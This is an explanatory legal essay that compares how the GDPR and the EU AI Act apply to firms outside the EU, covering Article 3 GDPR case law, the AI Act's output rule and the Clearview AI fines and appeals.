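# How the GDPR's reach over foreign firms compares with the EU AI Act's

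## How the GDPR decides which foreign firms it covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act are European Union laws with extraterritorial scope, which means they apply to some firms and conduct outside the EU. Both laws reach abroad because a firm can affect people in the EU without having an office there. For example, a company in California can sell to people in France or track their movements through their phones.

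The GDPR governs personal data, which is roughly any information about an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in 2016, and on 25 May 2018 it replaced Directive 95/46, a data protection law from 1995. It places duties on controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and on processors, which process it on a controller's behalf, as a cloud host does when it stores a retailer's customer records. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and models. Unlike the GDPR, it can cover a foreign firm because someone uses the output of the firm's AI system in the EU.

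Article 3 of the GDPR, *Territorial scope*, covers firms that meet either of two criteria. Article 3(1), the establishment criterion, covers firms with some kind of base in the EU. Article 3(2), the targeting criterion, covers firms with no such base that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 3(3) deals with places such as member states' embassies abroad. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) gives the fullest account of how regulators apply the two criteria. The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, which issue the fines. Its guidelines set out the authorities' shared interpretation but do not bind the courts.

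### An establishment in the EU

Article 3(1) applies when a controller or processor has an establishment in the EU and handles personal data "in the context of the activities" of that establishment, wherever the processing happens. The GDPR does not define "establishment", but Recital 22, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles, describes it as the real exercise of activity through "stable arrangements". The recital adds that the legal form of those arrangements is not decisive, so either a branch or a subsidiary can qualify.

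*Weltimmo* (2015), a case under the old directive, showed how little activity in a country is enough for its law to apply. According to *Protection of personal data* (2024), a Court of Justice of the European Union fact sheet on its own case law, Weltimmo was registered in Slovakia and ran Hungarian-language websites advertising properties in Hungary. When advertisers asked it to delete their data, it passed the data to debt collectors instead, and the Hungarian authority fined it. The Court held that Hungarian law could apply if the company pursued a real and effective activity in Hungary, "even a minimal one", through stable arrangements. The national court could take into account the language of the sites, the location of the properties and the fact that Weltimmo had a representative in Hungary who recovered its debts and represented it in proceedings. Inside Privacy's *Weltimmo CJEU rules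 on applicable law* notes that a single representative can suffice in some circumstances.

*Weltimmo* concerned which of two member states' laws applied to a company, and both laws implemented the same directive. The European Data Protection Board uses the same low threshold for an establishment to decide a more consequential question, whether a company from outside the EU falls under EU law through Article 3(1). In its view, one employee or agent in the EU may amount to an establishment, particularly for a business that operates online.

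The processing must also take place in the context of the establishment's activities. The leading authority on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain SL v AEPD*. Mario Costeja González wanted Google to remove links about him from its search results. Google Inc., in the United States, ran the search engine, and Google Spain, a subsidiary in Madrid, promoted the sale of advertising space on it. Google argued that the processing was unrelated to the Spanish company's activities because the parent alone did the indexing.

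The Court rejected this because the directive required processing in the context of the establishment's activities, not processing by the establishment itself. The advertising made the search engine profitable, and the search engine made the advertising possible, so the two activities were "inextricably linked". Google also displayed the results and the advertisements on the same page. The Court refused to read this requirement narrowly because lawmakers had given the directive a broad territorial scope so that companies could not evade it.

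The GDPR kept the phrase, and the earlier reasoning about it still applies. For a large foreign technology company, this often settles whether the GDPR applies, since a local sales office can bring in data processing that happens entirely on another continent. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a Chinese online shop that processes all its data in China and has an office in Berlin for marketing to EU customers. The office helps make the shop profitable, so the GDPR covers the processing connected with EU sales.

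A foreign firm does not have an establishment in the EU merely because its website is accessible there. Having an employee in the EU does not make the GDPR apply to processing unconnected with that employee's work, and the Board warns against treating even "the remotest links" as sufficient. Hiring a processor in the EU does not give a foreign controller an establishment there either. If a Mexican retailer that serves only Mexico sends its customer data to a Spanish processor, the processor must follow the GDPR's rules for processors, but the GDPR does not cover the retailer.

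Article 3(1) applies regardless of where the people concerned live. In another of the Board's examples, a French company runs a car-sharing app only for customers in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and the GDPR protects them all. Under the targeting criterion, by contrast, whether a company is covered depends on where the people are.

### Offering goods or services to people in the EU

Article 3(2) applies only if the personal data concern people who are in the EU when the company makes its offer or monitors their behaviour. Their citizenship and residence are irrelevant. The GDPR can therefore protect an American on holiday in Rome, but it does not apply to a bank in Taiwan that has German customers there and serves only the Taiwanese market.

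The GDPR covers a company with no presence in the EU only if the company targets people there, so a user's being in the EU is not enough. For example, an American in Rome might download a news app that its US publisher directs only at the US market, with prices only in dollars. The European Data Protection Board says the GDPR does not cover that app. It says the GDPR does cover a US start-up, also with no presence in the EU, whose city-mapping app serves tourists in New York, San Francisco, Toronto, Paris and Rome, because the start-up chose to offer its service to people while they are in two EU cities. The Board distinguishes intentional targeting from serving someone in the EU by accident, and a company need not cut off its existing customers when they travel to stay outside the GDPR.

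An offer counts whether or not anybody pays, so free online services can be covered. Regulators need evidence that makes it "apparent", in the words of Recital 23, that the company envisages offering services to people in one or more member states. Using an EU language or currency can count as evidence if customers can also order in that language, and so can references to customers in the EU. The recital also lists things that are not enough by themselves: a website that people in the EU can open, an email address, or a language in general use in the company's own country. An American company's English-language website is therefore weak evidence, even though English is an official language in Ireland.

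These signs closely follow *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof*, two consumer disputes that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided together in 2010. Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, had booked a freighter voyage with a German company, and Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, had booked rooms at an Austrian hotel online. EU rules let consumers sue in their home courts if the trader "directs" its activities to their country, and the Court had to decide what that means for a trader with a website.

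The Court reasoned that a trader who advertises in a foreign newspaper or on foreign television spends money to be known there, which shows an intention to attract customers there. A website can be reached from anywhere at no extra cost, whether or not the trader wants foreign customers, so its accessibility is not evidence of that intention. The Court added that if lawmakers had wanted accessibility to be enough, they would have made the existence of a website the condition. They had rejected a Commission suggestion along those lines. The European Parliament had also rejected wording that would have required a trader to direct its activity abroad "in a substantial way", so the trader's foreign business did not have to reach any particular size.

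The Court then named the evidence that does count. Offering services in a member state by name is a clear expression of intention, and so is paying a search engine to bring in consumers from other member states. Weaker signs, which may count in combination, include:

- telephone numbers with an international code
- a foreign or neutral domain name
- directions for travelling from another member state
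- testimonials from customers in several countries
- a language or currency other than the trader's own

The European Data Protection Board applies most of this list to Article 3(2) and adds the delivery of goods to member states. The Court gave ".com" and ".eu" as examples of neutral domain names, but the Board keeps only ".eu", which is sensible because so many of the companies in question are American and would have a ".com" address anyway. The Board acknowledges that "directing an activity" and "offering goods or services" are different notions, and says only that the older case law "might be of assistance". The list now bears on a more consequential question, since *Pammer* settled which of two EU courts would hear a contract dispute, while Article 3(2) helps determine whether a regulator may fine a company on another continent.

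The list works well in easy cases, such as a website in Turkey that makes and ships personalised photo albums. The site operates in English, French, Dutch and German, takes payment in euros, and delivers only to France, the Benelux countries and Germany. It is clearly aimed at customers in the EU, so the GDPR applies.

Article 3 applies to individual processing activities, not to a company as a whole, so the GDPR may cover only some of what a foreign firm does with data. One example is a Swiss university whose master's programme admits anyone with a suitable degree and enough German and English. The university does not advertise the programme specifically to students at EU universities and takes payment only in Swiss francs. The Board finds no intention to target people in the EU, so the GDPR does not cover the admissions data, even if some applicants are in the EU. The same university advertises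 its summer courses at German and Austrian universities, and the GDPR does cover the data it processes for those courses.

### Monitoring behaviour

Article 3(2) also covers foreign firms that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, whether or not they offer those people goods or services. Recital 24 describes monitoring as tracking people on the internet, including possible later profiling, especially to make decisions about them or to predict their preferences, behaviour and attitudes. The European Data Protection Board also counts tracking by other means, such as wearable devices. Its list of likely cases includes behavioural advertising, cookies, CCTV and location tracking for marketing.

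In one example, a US consultancy advises a French shopping centre on its layout, using Wi-Fi signals to track customers' movements around the building. The consultancy is monitoring those customers even though it sells them nothing and they may never learn that it exists.

For monitoring, neither the article nor the recital mentions an intention to target the EU. The Board adds its own limit by reading "monitoring" to imply that the controller has a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about behaviour, so not every online collection of data qualifies. Deciding whether it does requires looking at what the company intends to do with the data, particularly any profiling. It remains unclear, for example, whether a company monitors people if it collects their data but only its clients use the data to watch them, a question central to the Clearview AI litigation.

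Processors abroad can come under Article 3(2) too. Only a controller can decide to target people in the EU, but once it does, the Board regards any processor that carries out the related processing as covered. If a US company offers a health app to people in the EU and stores their data with a US cloud provider, the GDPR applies to both. On 11 December 2025 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Mobius Solutions, an Israeli marketing services company, €1 million for breaching processor obligations. According to Botchorichvili's *France: Non-EU processor fined for GDPR violations*, the fine arose from a data breach that affected the music service Deezer and exposed data on about 46 million users, more than nine million of them in France.

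### The representative

A company that comes under the GDPR through Article 3(2) has no establishment in the EU for a regulator to visit, so Article 27 requires it to appoint, in writing, a representative in a member state where some of the people whose data it processes are. A law firm or consultancy can do this under a service contract, and one representative can act for many clients. The company must name its representative in the information it gives to the people whose data it collects, but it does not have to notify any authority.

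Foreign public bodies are exempt, and so is occasional processing that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk and does not involve sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale. A company with regular customers in the EU will struggle to qualify for the second exemption, because the European Data Protection Board counts processing as occasional only when it falls outside the regular course of business.

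The representative answers questions from the public and the authorities and keeps a copy of the company's records of processing. Appointing one does not create an establishment, although in *Weltimmo* the company's representative in Hungary helped to show that it had one. The difference is probably that Weltimmo's representative collected debts, which is part of running the business, while an Article 27 representative is appointed to handle compliance.

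Lawmakers meant the representative to help with enforcement, and the Board accepts that an authority may address a fine against the foreign company to its representative. The company remains liable for the fine, however. An authority can hold the representative directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep the records and provide information on request. If the company has no assets in the EU, appointing a representative therefore does not give authorities any to collect from. Failing to appoint one is a further breach of the GDPR, but the fine for that breach would also have to be collected abroad.

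A company that falls under Article 3(2) because it has no establishment in the EU cannot use the one-stop shop, which lets companies with an EU base deal mainly with a single lead authority. It may have to deal with the authorities of several member states separately.

### Court rulings and reform since 2018

Most of this reading of Article 3(2) rests on the Board's guidelines, as the Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted the provision yet. The Court's July 2024 fact sheet lists only *Weltimmo* under applicable law, and that case concerned the directive that the GDPR replaced. The fact sheet is a selection, so it could omit a minor ruling, but it would probably include a leading judgment on the GDPR's reach over foreign firms.

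The wording of Article 3 is also unchanged, although the GDPR is under revision. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a working draft from March 2026, describes the changes to the GDPR as "targeted amendments". The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, as the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* highlights the definition of personal data, pseudonymisation, AI training and cookies, but not territorial scope. The Council must still negotiate with the Parliament, and the 2016 text of Article 3 applies until a new law takes effect.

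## How the AI Act covers foreign providers and output used in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for non-personal purposes. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and an employer that runs the software is a deployer.

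Article 2(1) determines which of these firms the Act covers. Its main rules are:

- Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the providers are based.
- Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU.
- Article 2(1)(c), the output rule, covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

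Article 2(1)(g) also applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". The Act gives them rights, such as a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but no duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended parts of Article 2, including the provisions on regulated products and data protection law, but not Article 2(1). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which compares the old and new wording, shows the same 2024 text for all four rules.

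### Placing AI on the EU market

Articles 2(1)(a) and (b) follow product safety law, which regulates goods when they reach the market, wherever the manufacturer is. A toymaker in Shenzhen must meet EU safety standards for the toys it sells in the EU, even if it has no office there. *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act* (Stieper and Denga, 2024) describes the Act as "originally conceived purely as a product safety law". The Act's vocabulary supports this description: "placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

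Recital 9, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces alongside Article 2, ties the rules for high-risk AI systems to existing product legislation. The laws it lists include the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020), which governs how authorities check products. Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems.

The AI Act takes on a targeting test through Article 6 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. An online seller anywhere in the world might receive an order from the EU, so product safety law needs a way to decide which online offers reach the EU market. Under Article 6, a product offered online counts as available in the EU if the offer targets end users there, which it does if the seller directs its activities to a member state by any means. The regulation's recitals add that an accessible website is not enough, and they treat languages, payment methods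 and delivery areas as evidence of targeting.

All of this closely resembles the GDPR's targeting criterion. Both probably derive from the rule on consumer contracts that the Court of Justice interpreted in *Pammer*, since that case concerned the phrase "directs its activities". It is less clear how Article 6 applies to AI that nobody sells, such as a free chatbot, because the article concerns products "offered for sale".

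### General-purpose models

Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the output rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose AI models. A model becomes part of a system when a developer combines it with other components, such as a user interface. A company that makes only the model comes under the Act by placing it on the EU market. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these models list ways of doing so, including through software libraries, downloads and application programming interfaces, which let other companies' software call the model.

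Suppose a US laboratory supplies a model only outside the EU. A Korean company gets the model from the laboratory, builds an app with it and sells the app in Germany. Under the guidelines, the laboratory is generally still the provider of a model on the EU market. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Korean company becomes the model's provider instead if the laboratory has clearly excluded such use.

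A model maker can therefore stay out of the EU market by clearly saying so, so its choice of market matters much as it does under the GDPR. The Korean company would instead have to document the model and publish a summary of training data that it may never have seen. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission will follow them in its own enforcement. Article 2 gives providers of AI systems no similar way to avoid the output rule.

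### The purpose and drafting of the output rule

Recital 22 justifies the output rule as a way to prevent circumvention of the Act and to protect people in the EU effectively. A company in the EU could send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor process it with a high-risk AI system, and receive only the results. The contractor would not have placed the system on the EU market, and nobody would have used the system itself in the EU, so without the output rule companies could avoid the Act this way.

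The rule was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered foreign providers and users (now called deployers) if the output was used in the EU. The European Parliament then tried to narrow it. According to Bartylla, Parliament's amendment added a requirement of intention to the article itself, but the institutions moved it to a recital in their final negotiations. Recital 22 therefore applies the Act to foreign firms as far as their systems' output is "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2(1)(c) requires only that the output is used there.

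The difference matters because recitals help courts to interpret an article but cannot override it. A court could rely on the recital to read "used" as requiring intention, or it could conclude that lawmakers considered an intention test for the article and chose to leave it out. Lawmakers reopened Article 2 in 2026 and did not resolve the question.

The Act's definitions also fit the output rule badly. A company is a provider only if it places a system on the market, which by definition means the EU market, or puts it into service. A strict reading could exclude a company whose system never reaches the EU, even though Article 2(1)(c) expressly covers providers in third countries. A court would probably avoid that reading because it would leave those words with so little effect.

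### The GDPR as a template

Commentators often present the GDPR as the model for the AI Act's reach. Fischer (2025), in *Noch eine extraterritoriale EU-Verordnung?*, tells Swiss financial firms that the Act follows the GDPR in its broad territorial scope. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) calls the Act's extraterritorial application similar to the GDPR's.

The drafters did not say this in the recitals on scope. Recital 9 refers to product legislation, recital 21 to a level playing field between EU and foreign providers, and recital 22 to circumvention. Recital 10 mentions the GDPR, but as a law that the AI Act leaves unaffected.

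The GDPR and the AI Act both cover companies with no presence in the EU, apply to free services, and require some foreign companies to appoint a representative. Preventing evasion is also an old concern in data protection law, and the Court relied on it in *Google Spain*.

However, the GDPR applies to controllers and processors of personal data, whereas the AI Act regulates AI systems and their output, even if these contain no personal data. The AI Act also lacks the GDPR's test of whether processing takes place "in the context of the activities" of an EU establishment. A sales office in Madrid can bring an American company's data processing under the GDPR, but on the wording of Article 2 of the AI Act, it would not by itself bring the company's AI system under that Act.

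The AI Act's rule on output used in the EU has no counterpart in GDPR Article 3. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French commentary, treats it as the more original part of the Act's scope. The GDPR may well have made lawmakers comfortable with regulating companies abroad, but they took most of the Act's scope rules from product safety law and added the output rule.

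Experts have also disagreed about which law reaches further. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the proposed Act had some extraterritorial reach, "although not to the same extent as the GDPR". Two years later, the White & Case lawyers Hickman and Harper wrote in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* that the Act's approach was much broader than that of GDPR Article 3(2). Changes to the Act's text after the 2021 proposal do not explain the disagreement, because the proposal's output rule had no intention requirement either.

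They probably differ because they compared different things. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the proposal did not cover exports from the EU. It would not cover a French developer that sells an AI system only in Morocco, because the developer places nothing on the EU market, whereas the GDPR protects the Moroccan customers of a French car-sharing app. Hickman and Harper looked only at companies outside the EU. The GDPR covers these companies if they target people in the EU, and the AI Act's output rule may cover them even if they do not. Hickman and Harper's comparison is more relevant to a foreign company.

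### Two cases under both laws

Suppose an Indian recruitment service uses its own AI system to score applicants for a Dutch employer. If the employer had access to the system, the service would be supplying it on the EU market, and Article 2(1)(a) would apply. If the employer receives only the scores, the output rule applies, because the employer uses them in the Netherlands to choose whom to interview. This is almost exactly the situation in recital 22, and the service clearly intends the employer to use the scores there. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives outsourced recruitment as its example of the output rule.

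The AI Act applies directly to the Indian service, but the GDPR may reach it only through its Dutch client. The clearest GDPR duties fall on the Dutch employer, a controller established in the EU. It must bind the service by contract to handle the data properly, and it must follow the rules on sending personal data abroad. It is less certain that the GDPR covers the service directly. Scoring applicants for an employer is not obviously an offer of services to the applicants, and the European Data Protection Board does not regard staff management, such as paying salaries, as an offer of services. The scoring might count as monitoring if the service also tracked the applicants' behaviour online.

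Suppose a Canadian company sells software for rating employees' performance, and sells it only in Canada. A customer in Toronto runs the software on its own computers and forwards a report to its Madrid office, which uses the report to decide on a promotion. The software company doesn't know about this. On the literal wording of Article 2(1)(c), the AI Act covers both the software company and its customer. If the recital's intention requirement applies, the result depends on whose intention counts, because the customer intended the Madrid office to use the report and the software company did not.

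The GDPR is clearer here. The software company never handles the employees' data, so it is neither a controller nor a processor, and the GDPR does not cover it. The customer has an establishment in Madrid, so the GDPR covers its processing of personal data connected with that office's work.

### The charge of overreach

The Toronto case illustrates the main objection to the output rule, which is that a company can come under the Act because of something another person does. Hickman and Harper give the example of a British design company that uses an AI image generator to create a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading, the Act now covers the design company, which had no reason to expect this. A contract forbidding use in the EU would not prevent this, because the customer could break it. Hickman and Harper conclude that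 almost any provider or deployer in the world risks coming under the Act for reasons beyond its control.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* notes that developers must anticipate, while building a system, whether anyone will later use its output in the EU. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a study of firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) still list the meaning of "used" among the questions that need careful interpretation. They ask the EU's AI Office for guidance aimed at other countries. Their example, a credit score that a company in Lagos or Nairobi produces and a European lender relies on, is a fairly easy case. They add that even firms outside the Act may feel its effects when EU clients write its requirements into contracts.

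The objection has reasonable answers. Without some rule of this kind, EU companies could buy results abroad from systems that would break the Act at home. The Act also excludes personal use, purely military systems and, subject to safeguards, foreign authorities cooperating with the EU on law enforcement.

A firm that comes under the Act can also have few duties. The heavier ones depend on what a system is for, and a logo generator is not high-risk. The design company would probably owe little beyond measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that lawmakers softened in 2026. This answers the concern about the logo but not the one about the Canadian company, because software for rating employees can be high-risk. The software's maker could face requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight because of one forwarded report.

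### Bartylla's test

Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at the University of Marburg, has proposed a more predictable meaning for "used in the Union". The proposal starts with AI-outsourcing, Bartylla's term for one company running the system and passing the output to another. Under the proposal, the output is used in the EU if supplying the system itself to the recipient would have counted as placing it on the EU market. The Indian recruitment service easily meets this condition.

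In AI-offshoring, the company that wants the output runs the system itself, but outside the EU. It might be an employer that evaluates applicants for an EU job at its headquarters abroad. For these cases Bartylla proposes three steps, in this order:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. An AI system that regulates the temperature of a server farm outside the EU therefore falls outside the rule, even if people in the EU depend on the servers.
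2. If another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when the activity falls within that law's territorial scope. The GDPR would often decide the matter, and banking or anti-discrimination law could do so in other cases.
3. If neither step settles the question, the output is used where the affected person is. This would apply to some systems used in arbitration, for example.

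Borrowing the scope of other laws is the most important part of the proposal, and Bartylla gives three reasons for it. First, those laws already balance protection against cross-border trade. EU banking law, for instance, does not cover a foreign bank when the customer alone initiated the relationship. Second, there is no sign that lawmakers meant the AI Act to upset such arrangements. Third, companies would find the output rule easier to predict.

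The remaining argument concerns Article 2(1)(g), which in Parliament's version covered affected people in the EU only if someone had placed the system on the EU market or put it into service there. The location of those people therefore could not bring a foreign company under the Act. The final text lacks that limit, but Bartylla sees no evidence of a change in policy. Making the location of affected people decisive under the output rule would undo Parliament's choice.

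The argument about predictability is persuasive, and the test would bring the GDPR's targeting criterion into many AI Act cases. The argument from Article 2(1)(g) is weaker, since lawmakers may have removed the limit because they no longer wanted it. Under Recital 22, one purpose of the output rule is also to protect people in the EU, which counts against considering their location last. A hiring decision can fall under both data protection and anti-discrimination law, which may treat a foreign employer differently.

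Bartylla would assess the intention of whoever uses the system, because the provider generally does not care where the output goes. Knowing that the output will be used in the EU would be enough, so the Toronto customer's knowledge would satisfy the requirement. Bartylla argues from the principle of proportionality in Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights that the output rule should not bind a provider that has done everything reasonable to prevent use of its system's output in the EU, such as building warnings into the system.

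This limit would answer much of the charge of overreach, and it resembles the Commission's treatment of model makers that exclude the EU. Oddly, though, a small Canadian company that has never thought about the EU would have a weaker defence than a large company with a legal department, because it will have issued no warnings. Authorities would also have to stop providers from relying on a standard warning while knowingly serving EU clients through intermediaries. The proposal is one scholar's interpretation and does not bind courts or authorities.

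### Systems that developers use in-house

The output rule might cover AI systems that a developer never releases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) describes a developer outside the EU that runs a highly capable system abroad to speed up its own AI research and shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them in their work. Article 2(1)(c) could apply because the Act's definition of an AI system does not exclude internal systems and research results can count as output.

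Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal systems, partly because of two exceptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems, "including their output", that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) could matter a great deal, because a company that also used the system for legal or personnel work would find it harder to rely on the exception.

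Even if the output rule covers the system, it does not cover the general-purpose model inside it. Pistillo argues that the model can come under Article 2(1)(a) instead, because recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

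## Clearview AI and the fines that Europe could not collect

Clearview AI, a US company, sells facial recognition searches to police forces and security agencies. It built its database from photographs on the public internet, including some of people in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024, four EU data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner fined it for breaking the GDPR or the near-identical UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Clearview has no office in the EU and does not appear to have paid any of the fines.

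The Upper Tribunal's ruling in the British case, *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), describes how the service works. Automated programs copy images from public websites, along with captions, web addresses and the names of social media profiles. Clearview discards images without faces. An algorithm turns each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar faces get similar numbers.

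A client then uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify. The system converts that face into a vector, compares it with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 similar images with links to their sources. The client decides whether they show the same person. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) gives a current figure of more than 60 billion.

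### Five decisions against one company

The authorities relied on the monitoring rule in Article 3(2). They could not use the establishment criterion, because Clearview had no base in Europe. The rule on offering goods or services also fit poorly, since Clearview offers its searches to police forces, not to the people in its database. By 2022 its clients were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. A few British clients had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020, but they made only 721 searches.

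Since the one-stop shop was not available, each authority reached its own decision.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Italy | Fine unpaid and data not deleted by April 2025 |
| UK | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop obtaining and using UK residents' data, and delete it | Under appeal |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece, and delete it | No reported payment |
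| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, and delete it | Further €5.2 million penalty in 2023 for not showing compliance |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | No reported payment |

The four EU fines total €90.5 million, excluding the extra penalties. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports the Italian result, and Privacy Company's *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI's recent fine* (2024) gives the date of the Dutch fine.

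### What counts as monitoring

Clearview challenged the British fine, and the case has produced the most detailed judicial interpretation of the monitoring rule so far. It began in the First-tier Tribunal, which ruled in October 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to issue the fine or the order.

Clearview had argued mainly that it was outside the law's territorial scope, and it lost on that point. The tribunal found that Clearview's clients monitored people's behaviour and that Clearview's processing was closely related to that monitoring. It still ruled for Clearview because Article 2 of the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, which the tribunal took to include work for foreign police and security agencies.

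The Commissioner appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal set the decision aside. The Commissioner's office states in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that three of its four grounds of appeal succeeded. The fourth concerned the British trial, an issue the Commissioner had not pursued properly at the first hearing.

The two tribunals disagreed about whether Clearview itself monitors anyone. The First-tier Tribunal thought it does not, because turning faces into vectors is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about behaviour. The Upper Tribunal thought it does, and compared the database to a camera in a hotel lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests once the camera starts recording, even if nobody ever watches the footage, because it records them so that someone can check the footage if needed.

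The Upper Tribunal also rejected Clearview's argument that it doesn't sort its data by behaviour. Anyone who wants to monitor people would organise the information by person, which is what Clearview does. The evidence included Clearview's photographs of one man smoking, drinking, performing music, posing with the same child over time and carrying a handgun, along with police mugshots. Clearview had gathered all of this before any client searched for him.

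On this reading, monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing personal data for later profiling, even if another company does the profiling. This definition is broad, and its limits could be hard to set, because an ordinary search engine also collects and organises a lot of information about people. The best limit is probably the purpose of the processing, which the European Data Protection Board also emphasises. Clearview's marketing materials presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them.

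### Responsibility for what clients do

Article 3(2) covers processing "related to" monitoring, and the Upper Tribunal held that this can include monitoring by someone else. The article would therefore cover Clearview even if only its clients monitored people.

Clearview argued that "related to" must apply the same way to monitoring as to offers of goods or services, where, in its view, the law covers only the company making the offer. The tribunal replied that the phrase requires a connection in both cases, but one that can take a different form in each. It also pointed out that the article refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour, not monitoring by the company in question. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words.

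Clearview also complained, much as critics of the AI Act's output rule do, that it could not know how clients used their search results. The tribunal rejected this argument because Clearview knew in general what the service was for and sold it on that basis. The Canadian software company whose customer forwards a report to Madrid lacks that knowledge, so the tribunal's reasoning would not apply to it.

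The AI Act may not cover Clearview, even though it bans the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, which fairly describes Clearview's method. If the company sells nothing in the EU and only police in the Americas use the results, it is hard to say that anyone uses the system's output in the EU. That would change if, for example, an American police force passed a match to German police who acted on it. The GDPR reaches Clearview more easily because it protects the people in the photographs, wherever the police searching for them are.

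### Comity

Clearview's broader argument was about comity, the principle that a state's courts and laws should respect the sovereign acts of other states. Everyone in the case agreed that the GDPR does not regulate foreign governments. Clearview argued that its work was so bound up with its clients' police and security work that regulating one meant regulating the other "by the back door", though it did not claim to be a state body or a state's agent. It said that an agency uploading a photograph and Clearview returning the matches were two parts of the same activity.

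The Upper Tribunal found that Clearview and its clients perform separate tasks, one after the other, and that Clearview processes a great deal of data before any client is involved. The judges knew of no authority that extends immunity to a private company selling a service to a state. They read the exclusion in Article 2 as covering only powers that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security, and not the activities of foreign states, which international law already protects.

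Clearview also relied on a presumption in British law that statutes do not apply abroad. It cited a 2007 House of Lords case in which Lord Rodger said that asserting authority over people outside the country would usually be objectionable to other states and "futile in practice". Clearview argued from this that courts should give a law the narrowest foreign reach its words allow. The tribunal accepted the presumption but rejected that argument. Lawmakers had expressly extended the GDPR to companies abroad, so the judges had to interpret its words in the normal way.

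That is convincing as a reading of the GDPR, but it does less to answer the concern behind the argument, that an order to delete data could make a lawful police tool less useful in another country. *French and British Data Authority's Latest Actions Are Unjust* (2021), from the ITIF, a US think tank, makes this objection to the early French and British orders, saying that they would have grave implications for safety in the United States. It adds that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in photographs lawfully published online. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a legal basis for processing public photographs too.

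Clearview could raise some of these concerns at a later stage. It had argued that applying the whole GDPR to it would be disproportionate because so little of its activity concerned the UK. The Upper Tribunal said proportionality was relevant to whether the fine and the order were justified, not to whether the Commissioner had the power to issue them.

### The appeal and its weight in the EU

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues as the campaign group Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner, describes them:

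- whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour
- whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients
- whether work for foreign states takes that processing outside the law

Privacy International argues that the first could settle the case, because Clearview does not claim immunity for monitoring of its own.

According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview told the court that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The parties have spent more than four years disputing whether the Commissioner could act. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the company broke the law.

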